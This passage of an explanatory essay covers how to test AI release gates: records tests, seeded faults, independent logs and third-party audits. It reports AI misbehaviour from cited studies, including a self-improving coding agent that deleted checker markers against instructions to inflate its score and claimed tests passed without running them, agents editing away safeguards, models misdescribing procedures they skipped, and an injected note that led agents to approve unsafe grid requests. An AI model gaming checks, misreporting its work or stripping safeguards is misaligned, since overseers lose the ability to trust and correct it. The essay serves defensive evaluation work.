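Raheemy and colleagues studied the problem in American construction, using three groups of experienced safety practitioners and visits to eleven active sites. They distinguish activities with no real value from useful ones that people carry out wastefully. For example, a briefing before dangerous work may be valuable, but not if the workers can't follow it. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from an Australian safety institute, quotes an electrician in the study: "I do a lot of paper rather than focusing on my actual work."

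Such complaints are good evidence of how workers spend their time but weaker evidence about injuries, because workers may dislike a form that protects them. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries. They also warn that carelessly removing clutter could remove something that works.

The formula shows when more logging would do more harm than good. Suppose a new logging requirement would raise coverage from 90% to 100%, but the engineers who maintain the log also respond to alerts. They currently stop 90% of detected harms in time. If the extra work pushes that share below 81% (0.9 × 0.9), users will suffer more harm than before, even though the log is complete.

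A gate's owner can limit unnecessary records by giving each new record requirement an end date. Before renewing it, the owner should ask which decision the record has changed, or which investigation would fail without it. The owner would probably keep the monitor's name in an agent's log but drop a weekly form that repeats the name.

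## Testing the gate with releases known to be unsafe

Before trusting a gate, its owner can try it on releases for which the right decision is already known. Two tests are enough to show whether the gate confuses records with behaviour. In a *records test*, the owner changes an agent's records but not its behaviour. The gate's verdict on the agent's safety should not improve. In a *fault test*, the owner adds a known fault to the agent while keeping its records complete. The gate should block the agent.

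| Release submitted to the gate | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| Unsafe agent with few records | Hold |
| The same unsafe agent with complete records | Hold |
| Safe agent with complete records | Release |
| The same agent with a seeded fault and complete records | Hold |

### Changing only the records

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 3% of tasks, and the gate's limit is 0.5%. The owner submits it once with a sparse log, then again with the monitor's name, version numbers, signed review forms and a better-written report. The gate should block it both times. The second submission should include no new test results, because enough clean trials can legitimately get an unchanged agent through. In a similar test, Solozobov's demonstration gate goes from "blocked" to "passed", which is harmless as long as nobody takes the pass to mean the agent is safe.

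The owner should also try removing records, because a score can improve when a record disappears. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. In one experiment, the agent had to fix a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. The model once reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

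To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. A hidden checker then looked for those markers in the model's text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. One version of the agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after two rounds of changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find even though the model could still invent tool calls. Another version had actually reduced the problem but scored only 1.67, so anyone choosing by score would have picked the wrong one. Hiding the checker didn't prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see how it worked.

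A gate can avoid this mistake by treating a missing marker as missing evidence. To check this, the owner can take a release that should fail and delete one kind of record at a time. If the release passes after any deletion, the gate is counting a missing record as a good result.

### Seeding a fault

Software engineers have seeded faults in programs for decades, using a technique called mutation testing. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a student paper in 1971 and published it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a "less than" sign in place of a "greater than" sign. It then runs the program's tests on every copy. The share of faulty copies that the tests catch, called the mutation score, measures the quality of the tests rather than the program. Lipton and his colleagues conjectured that tests good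 enough to catch simple faults would also catch most complicated ones.

To test a gate, an engineer copies an agent that has passed it and removes the check that stops the copy from deleting other people's files. The engineer then confirms that the copy does delete them, because a harmless change should pass the gate. The team runs its usual release tests on the faulty copy and submits the new results with complete records. The reviewers shouldn't know which releases contain faults.

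Suppose the gate blocks all 20 seeded faults. By the same calculation as for clean trials, this result supports only a block rate above about 86% (0.05^(1/20)) with 95% confidence. The owner would need 59 faults, all blocked, to support a rate above 95%, and 299 to support one above 99%. If one of the 20 faults got through, the 86% bound would drop to about 78%. Twenty versions of the same missing permission check would be much weaker evidence than 20 different faults.

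A gate can also block every seeded fault by blocking everything, so a high detection rate can be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used AI models to judge the work of a simulated customer-support agent, and seeded 300 faults in runs that had been correct. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

A larger model read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left this text unchanged, so the model couldn't detect them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each kind of fault, and flagged the clean versions just as often. When Mohammadi gave this model the full record and told it to check every step, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and flagged none of the clean runs. But it was poor at noticing when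 the agent had promised the customer something it hadn't done. It always caught one of the four invented promises, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

The owner should therefore also submit each faulty agent's clean twin, and subtract the percentage of clean twins the gate blocks from the percentage of faulty agents it blocks. If the gate blocks all 20 faulty agents and 15 of their 20 clean twins, the difference is only 25 percentage points.

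### Choosing faults that resemble real ones

A developer's own incident reports are a good first source of faults, since undoing a fix recreates a real mistake. Public bug reports are another source. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) defined fourteen kinds of change based on faults found in agent software and its issue reports. They applied these changes to ten multi-agent systems and ran tests on 1,084 faulty versions.

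Three sets of tests, designed to imitate common practice, caught only 40% to 56% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool. They did worst, at 19% to 28%, when a restriction had disappeared from the configuration without any other change to the agent's access. An agent missing one restriction can still do its ordinary work, so ordinary tasks seldom expose the fault, and testers have to ask the agent to do the forbidden thing. A fourth set, which included a test for every restriction, caught every fault, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only faults that such tests could reveal.

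Some faults, such as swapping two agents' instructions or making a tool return errors, didn't show in the configuration's list of agents, tools and permissions. A gate that only compares configuration files would pass releases with these faults, but running the agents often revealed the difference.

The size of a fault also matters. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, distinguishes changes that stop a service from starting from small defects that let it keep running while errors spread. Almost any gate would block an agent that crashes on launch, so seeding that fault would teach the gate's owner very little. The study also recommends checking that the test tasks reach the faulty code and that the fault then has a visible effect.

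An owner who wants to find a gate's blind spots can design faults to get past it. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to do this for ordinary programs. A language model uses the existing tests to write a faulty version of the program that might pass them. A larger set of tests then checks whether the fault is real. An owner could do the same with a gate's published criteria in place of the existing tests. But faults designed this way can't show how often the gate would catch ordinary mistakes, so the owner should keep them separate from the faults used to estimate a block rate.

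Even well-chosen faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk, an automatic checker found failures in 13 of 60 cases, all from stopping too early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 seeded early stops. Most of the failures it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had solved the customer's problem, which none of the seeded ones did. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to apply the 86% bound only to faults like those in the test.

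### When good behaviour hides a lost safeguard

A gate that scored only behaviour would pass the records test, but it could still let an agent become less safe. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents that improve themselves by editing their harness, which consists of the prompts, notes and rules around a model that stays the same. After each edit, a gate runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and decides whether to keep the new one.

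In one of their two test environments, an assistant keeps notes of login details for several people, and may use the wrong person's. Four written safeguards overlap:

- Every note names the person it belongs to.
- The assistant uses a login from its notes only if it matches the requester's own.
- After logging in, the assistant checks whose account it has opened.
- The assistant uses only the requester's login details and never acts on anyone else's account.

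The other environment also has four safeguards and involves clean-up jobs that could destroy data still in use. The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, most with eight rounds of edits. The simplest rule accepted any version that solved more tasks. Other rules required a statistically significant gain or checked separately for harm. In 393 of the loops, every proposed edit deleted one safeguard, and in the other 18 a language model rewrote the text freely.

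#### Why the gate doesn't notice

With the main model in the study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two login safeguards was enough to keep harm below the researchers' limit of 5%. Deleting one while the other remained hardly changed the agent's behaviour, and So and colleagues call such deletions "masked". Masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of risky tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. A typical batch contained about four risky tasks, so after a masked deletion, a gate that checked them all for harm would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any (1 − 0.984⁴).

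Whether the deletion passed the gate therefore depended almost entirely on how many tasks the agent completed, and small differences in that number are often due to chance. Five of six login loops ended with the agent unprotected under the simplest rule, compared with none when the gate required a significant gain.

The agent can lose most of its safeguards without reaching that point. In one loop, the gate rejected any version that caused new harm in its batch, but it accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the rule about matching the requester's login. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs, which was within the limit. In the same harness, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused them in 57.5% of runs. That model had caused no harm with all four safeguards in place, so the harm came from removing them.

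Two stronger models stayed at or below 0.05 with the same reduced harness. The weaker model completed only about 5% of ordinary tasks in this environment, so few developers would choose it as a replacement. The experiment shows that a harness can pass with one model and be dangerous with another, but it doesn't show how often developers make such a change.

#### Why larger batches can make it worse

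Requiring a significant gain stops a gate from accepting the deletion of a safeguard by luck, but some safeguards do lower the agent's success rate. In the clean-up jobs, one safeguard made the agent ask the data's owner before deleting anything, and by design, some owners never replied. When this made the agent fail 15% of its jobs, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection, while all six with 40-task batches lost it.

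If the new version fails none of the tasks that the old one solved, it must solve at least five extra tasks to pass the significance test, because the chance of five differences all favouring it by luck is 1/32, or about 3%. Deleting the safeguard lets it solve three extra tasks on average in a batch of 20, and six in a batch of 40. The chance of solving at least five extra is roughly 17% in the smaller batch and 74% in the larger one.

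The larger batch measures a real gain more accurately, but the score doesn't count the protection the agent loses. With 120-task batches, five of six loops lost their protection even when keeping the safeguard meant losing only about 3% of jobs. These batches reused the same 60 ordinary tasks, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure.

#### Two remedies and many failed predictions

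One remedy is to freeze the text of the safeguards. In four loops where a model could rewrite everything else, the final agents caused no harm when run with the original model and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with the weaker one. But the owner has to know which text to freeze. One agent's unfrozen text gained a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

The other remedy is to remove one safeguard at a time from the proposed version and accept the version only if it stays below the harm limit every time. Under this rule, all six login loops ended protected, and ordinary task success did not fall. The rule also protected every loop in a version of the clean-up jobs with a tight limit on steps, but the agents' job completion rate was 35 percentage points lower than under the simplest rule because they kept safeguards that used up steps. The rule tests whole safeguards, so it can miss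 a gradual weakening of their wording, as it did in all three loops that allowed free rewriting.

Testers can apply the same idea to an ordinary release gate by switching off one safeguard at a time in a test copy and checking whether the others still prevent harm. They should repeat this whenever the developer changes the underlying model.

Before running the tests, So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine partly held and six could not be scored. Only seven of the 14 tests behind their main claims came out as predicted. Another five had results in the expected direction, but weaker or stronger than predicted. In the remaining two, gates that checked for harm protected the agents less well than expected. For example, the researchers predicted that checking every risky task in the batch would protect all the loops when each hazard had only one safeguard,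 but five of six lost their protection. The central finding about masked deletions is fairly convincing because it follows from how overlapping safeguards work. The size of the effect in real products is unknown, since the study had only two environments and the researchers planted most of the deletions.

### Falsifiable release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes making deliberately broken versions a permanent part of the gate. Developers would write the acceptance tests for a feature before building it. The tests must be code that returns a pass or a fail, and every later release must pass the old tests as well as the new ones. A small set of safety conditions stays the same from release to release. One is that an agent can't act without a single-use token, which a control program issues only after approving that action. Another allows the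 system to tighten its own policy but requires a person to approve any loosening.

Soni built an agent system called Antahkarana on these principles and checked the conditions about tokens and stopping an agent on a simplified model of its control logic. The checking program examined all 291 states the model can reach and found no violation. It then examined versions that Soni had broken on purpose. In one, an action could bypass the control program, and the checker found a way to do this in four steps. Soni explains the reason for this test: "A checker that cannot fail proves nothing." Later releases added more conditions, including some on memory and self-improvement. Across all the releases, the checkers caught all 40 broken versions.

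Checking every possible state in a model of the control logic gives stronger evidence about that logic than any number of clean trials, which only sample those states. A developer can't pass this check by adding a field to a log. If the check passes and the real software matches the model, the agent can't act without approval.

But the control program may wrongly approve a deletion, because it relies partly on a learned risk score, which is outside the model. If that score rates a dangerous deletion as harmless, the program will issue a token and the agent will delete the file, and every condition will still be satisfied. A gate for this system would still need behaviour tests with a limit on harmful deletions.

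The real software may also differ from the model. Soni replayed a million synthetic records of legal behaviour through the model, which accepted them all, and added monitors that sample what the running system does. Soni acknowledges that these measures reduce the gap but do not close it.

The conditions for self-improvement also leave room for masked deletions. The system can adopt a change only if the change brings a verified gain, passes attack tests and can be undone in one step. The system can't edit the gate's criteria, rely only on old tests or count its own confidence as success. None of these conditions requires the safeguards to keep overlapping. If a safeguard is in the agent's prompt and not in the protected policy, an edit that removes it for a real gain could meet every condition.

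The 40 broken versions can't be used to estimate a block rate the way a sample of realistic faults could. Soni wrote both the checkers and the faults they had to catch, and all the published results come from Soni's own tests. A planned challenge for outside attackers was not complete when the proposal appeared.

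## Deciding who writes and who checks the records

At most gates, the team that wants the release also writes most of the records about it. The gate's owner can rely less on that team by deciding, before anyone opens a log, which records would settle a claim and which of those someone outside the team has to write.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through the example of a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails files to people. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't say what counts as approval, which months it covers or where the proof would be. According to Zhao, a claim needs four things before an auditor can check it:

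1. the policy it refers to, including the version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The list adapts a rule from accounting that auditors should find out whether they can get the evidence before they accept a job. "Our agent is safe" fails immediately. The firm's sentence can be revised to claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the email before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does). The revised claim is narrower, and a customer would want to know that it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person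 approve several documents at once.

The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every email and that every email complied with the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### One month of emails

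Zhao invented the firm's records as a teaching example. Three programs write them. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through records deliveries.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
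| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows a prior approval | This email complied | Three separate writers recorded matching details |
| For an email to a press address, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | March claim contradicted | A click in the agent's own window isn't the approval that P-7 requires |
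| For another email, the agent's log names no approval, and the server lost its log for that hour | This email undecidable | Somebody may have approved it |
| The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account | Fourth email undecidable | A person may have used the account |

The email to the press address is enough to disprove the March claim. Without that email, the auditor would still have to match every March delivery to an approval before calling the claim supported. A developer who shows a reviewer one fully documented email has therefore proved very little about the month.

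Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. At a release gate, the developer usually should, because it was in the best position to keep the record.

### Why a perfectly signed log can omit the harmful email

Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent, and proves that each is necessary by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. Since "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

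A second record that the agent doesn't write can distinguish the two cases. The mail gateway's log would show the third email. An auditor should check each log against the other, because a delivery missing from the agent's log suggests an omission, and an entry in the agent's log with no matching delivery suggests that the agent made it up.

*Approval has to cover the specific action.* If the server recorded only that a user had approved "sending the summary", the same approval could cover an email to the client or to a journalist. Even a precise approval doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving. Requiring a click for every email might make this worse, since people who click all day stop reading. Zhao prefers letting a person approve a limited batch, which an auditor can still check.

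*A log needs separate tests for tampering and completeness.* In a hash chain, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But if the agent sends an email and never logs it, the chain stays intact. The log's owner could also rewrite the whole chain unless an outsider holds a copy of an earlier fingerprint. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's supporting software kept about itself. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

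The proofs assume that the second writer is accurate and that the team under audit can't change the second writer's records. The team could change them at a company where the same engineers run both the agent and the mail gateway. The agent must also have no way to send email except through the gateway, since an agent that can open a webmail account in a browser can send email that the gateway doesn't record.

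The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore meet the logging duty without keeping the records needed to answer the question its customers care about.

### Agents as authors of their own records

Agents' descriptions of their own work can also be wrong, even when nobody intends to deceive. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave AI models 50 files to check and told them how to do it, for example by opening each file individually instead of processing them in one batch. None of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions that used the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and then did not follow it.

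Compliance averaged 97% when the models were told to write down a reason for each decision, but 4% when they were told to find and mask personal information before analysing a file, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. This suggests that if a release gate requires both a privacy step and a written account of it, models may produce only the account. The two instructions were tested in separate tasks, so the result doesn't show that models wrote false reasons for steps they had skipped.

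Compliance rates depended heavily on wording. When Shin explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, though GPT-4o stayed at zero. A single correction fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried one, and removing the batch tools raised average compliance from zero to 75%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the zero rate is a poor estimate of how today's agents behave. It is still a good reason to check what an agent did before accepting its summary.

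Reading the summary more carefully may not help. When nine people saw only the models' text, their majority vote did not correctly identify any of 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Six AI judges averaged between 40% and 53% accuracy on the full set of sessions, where random guessing would get about 33%. A program that read the log of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler version of the question.

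Shin uses the data processing inequality to argue that no reader could reliably detect the problem from text alone. The argument holds for any behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, but the AI judges did better than guessing, so there may have been some traces. Shin's other theorem, that training makes the gap inevitable, covers only training that rewards text without observing actions. A developer that also rewards agents for what they do has a way to reduce the gap.

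The software that runs the agent writes the tool-call log, so the log is better evidence than the agent's own account. But this software usually belongs to the developer, and Dai and colleagues' experiment shows what such a log can miss. The log can help a developer check its agent, but an outsider checking the developer needs a record from a source other than the developer.

### A checker that sees what the agent sees

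A gate that is separate from an agent can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) demonstrated this on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on nearby lines, so the operator sometimes limits solar output. An agent asks to lift a limit, and a gate calculates whether the voltage would stay within the legal range. Both rely on the same estimate of the grid's condition, which is based partly on data from the solar equipment. Xia simulated an attacker who falsified that data just enough to make dangerous requests look safe.

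| Gate | Unsafe requests approved during the attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's evidence and tests it for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Does the same, and asks the solar equipment again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's evidence with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Adds readings from four customers' electricity meters and a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

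Without the attack, the gate in the first row would have rejected 99% of the same unsafe requests. Its calculations were sound, but the attacker controlled their inputs. Making the gate stricter stopped most of the unsafe requests, but it also blocked every safe one. The independent meters worked much better. They blocked 22% of safe requests, but that share would be lower in ordinary use because Xia chose requests within 1% of the limit.

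The gate also has to let the independent evidence overrule the rest. When Xia blended the four meter readings into the shared estimate, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests. When the gate used the same readings to check the voltage directly, it approved 8% of them. Both gates were set to reject about the same share of safe requests. An AI gate that averages an outside test with the developer's own tests could weaken the outside result in the same way.

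The gate with the meters was less independent than it first appeared. It still used the solar equipment's reported output to predict how far the voltage would rise, and an attacker who knew this got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia replaced the reported output with the operator's own settings, after which attacks designed for this gate succeeded 20% of the time. The gate also relied on the same records as the rest of the system to identify which wire each customer was connected to. When those records were wrong, it approved 12% of unsafe requests. A gate's owner should therefore trace every input to its source, including the inputs to the checker.

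AI agents didn't fail the way the ordinary gate did, although Xia expected them to. Three Claude models could read the customers' meters through their tools, and usually did so without being told to. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit. However, when Xia inserted a note that verification wasn't required, the agents approved three of 87 unsafe requests. A gate outside the agents blocked all three.

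Xia then let two of the models call the gate as a tool. They used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making its use compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate also missed nearly all the remaining ones. The simulations covered only one grid and one family of models. They suggest that good evidence helps whether the agent or the gate reads it, and that a compulsory gate mostly protects against cases where something persuades the agent not to check.

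### When paperwork costs almost nothing

If a detailed safety case takes specialists weeks to write, it is at least weak evidence that somebody spent weeks thinking about the system. But a language model can draft a fluent one in minutes, whether the agent is safe or unsafe. The likelihood ratio of a well-written document then falls towards 1, meaning that it barely helps reviewers tell safe agents from unsafe ones. The same is true of a log field that every team can add in an afternoon. The tests described in the document are still as useful as before if somebody ran them.

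When writing takes little effort, files also get longer, which can hide false claims among true ones. Suppose a safety file contains five false claims, and a reviewer has time to check 25 claims chosen at random. If the file has 50 claims, the reviewer has about a 97% chance of finding at least one false one. If a model adds 450 true but trivial claims, the chance falls to about 23%. The gate's owner can prevent this by limiting the number of claims, or by having the reviewer choose from a short list of claims that would change the decision if false.

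Reviewers can use AI too. In September 2026, a consultancy began selling external quality assessments by a team mostly of AI agents, as Gaetano (2026) reported in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*. The following month, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued guidance warning financial auditors that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen supervision and scepticism, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. An AI reviewer that receives only the developer's file is in much the same position as Xia's ordinary gate. It is more useful if it can query logs written by other parties and rerun some of the tests.

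Automated drafting could also improve safety if it gives engineers more time to respond to alerts. To test whether good writing sways reviewers too much, the gate's owner can have a model write the best safety case it can for an agent with a deliberately planted fault. If the reviewers approve the agent, they are relying too much on the document.

### When auditors stopped working for the plants they audited

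The best evidence on who should choose and pay the checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings taken on three visits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

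On paper, the system had strict safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

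The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
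- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants audited under the old rules, whose auditors didn't know this could happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. A reading just under the limit let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean, and making one up cost less than measuring.

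| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with rechecks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate rechecks that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so it's unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted better auditors. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the rechecks found, so some false reporting remained.

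About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Better records reduced harm here because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits.

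Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but it comes from comparing years rather than from random assignment. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Under either set of rules, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year. The results also may not carry over to other industries.

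### Who pays AI auditors, and what they can see

In their January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues say that outside auditors should, depending on the audit, be able to inspect a model's internals, review how the company trained it and allocated computing power, read records of the company's decisions, and interview staff. They grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the top level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good audit depends partly on what the company chooses to tell the auditor.

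Brundage and colleagues address several of the problems found in Gujarat. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much as the colleges checked readings in Gujarat. They call for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. Two of the proposal's authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit commercially from more auditing.

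AIUC and the AICPA launched a joint certification in October 2026. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as agents obeying instructions hidden in a web page or taking actions nobody authorised (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

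Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against the standard, says that auditors must review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts. A company can't prepare for those prompts just by improving its policy documents. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Buyers also need the results, so they should ask how many tests the product failed and how many failures would have prevented certification.

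If AI companies choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, as companies usually do for SOC 2, the auditors will have the same incentive that the Gujarat experiment removed. The allegations against Delve, which the company denies, also involve SOC 2. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, as Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, but new criteria wouldn't by themselves change who hires the auditor.

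AIUC's insurance business might provide a counterweight. The company offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, according to Schellman, which also audits against the standard. An insurer that covers a certified agent can lose money if the certificate is wrong, whereas Gujarat's auditors originally lost nothing by being inaccurate. But the incentive is only as strong as AIUC's share of the losses, and an insurer has little reason to worry about harms its policies exclude. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. A buyer should know this before relying on an AIUC certificate for an Anthropic product, although it doesn't make the certificates unreliable.

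#### Confidentiality and cost

AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. They have legitimate reasons, since an auditor with full access could leak a model or a way to defeat its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. A few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and the public could receive a redacted report. These measures answer the objection to access better than the objection to publication, because readers of a redacted report still have to trust the auditor.

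Developers can also object that serious audits are expensive and slow. The Gujarat experiment suggests they do cost more, since its fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. The old fees were low partly because auditors skipped work. Repeating automated tests can be cheap, and Xia's main set of 1,500 agent runs cost $61. Expert time is harder to save, so it makes sense to recheck a random sample. If an auditor falsified ten results and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one was rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

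Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a developer might reasonably object to one that also advises a competitor. Rechecking works best for results that somebody else can reproduce, such as how often an agent deletes files without permission. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so paying auditors to agree with a second opinion might teach them to write what they expect the other expert to write.

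A company can apply much of this at its own release gate without waiting for a law. A central safety office could choose the testers and pay them from its own budget, so that the product team can't replace a strict tester with a lenient one. The office could rerun one test in five on the same version of the agent, without warning, and give more work to testers whose results are confirmed. Everyone involved would still work for a company that wants to release the product, so outsiders should do some of the reruns and report the results directly to the people who decide on the release.
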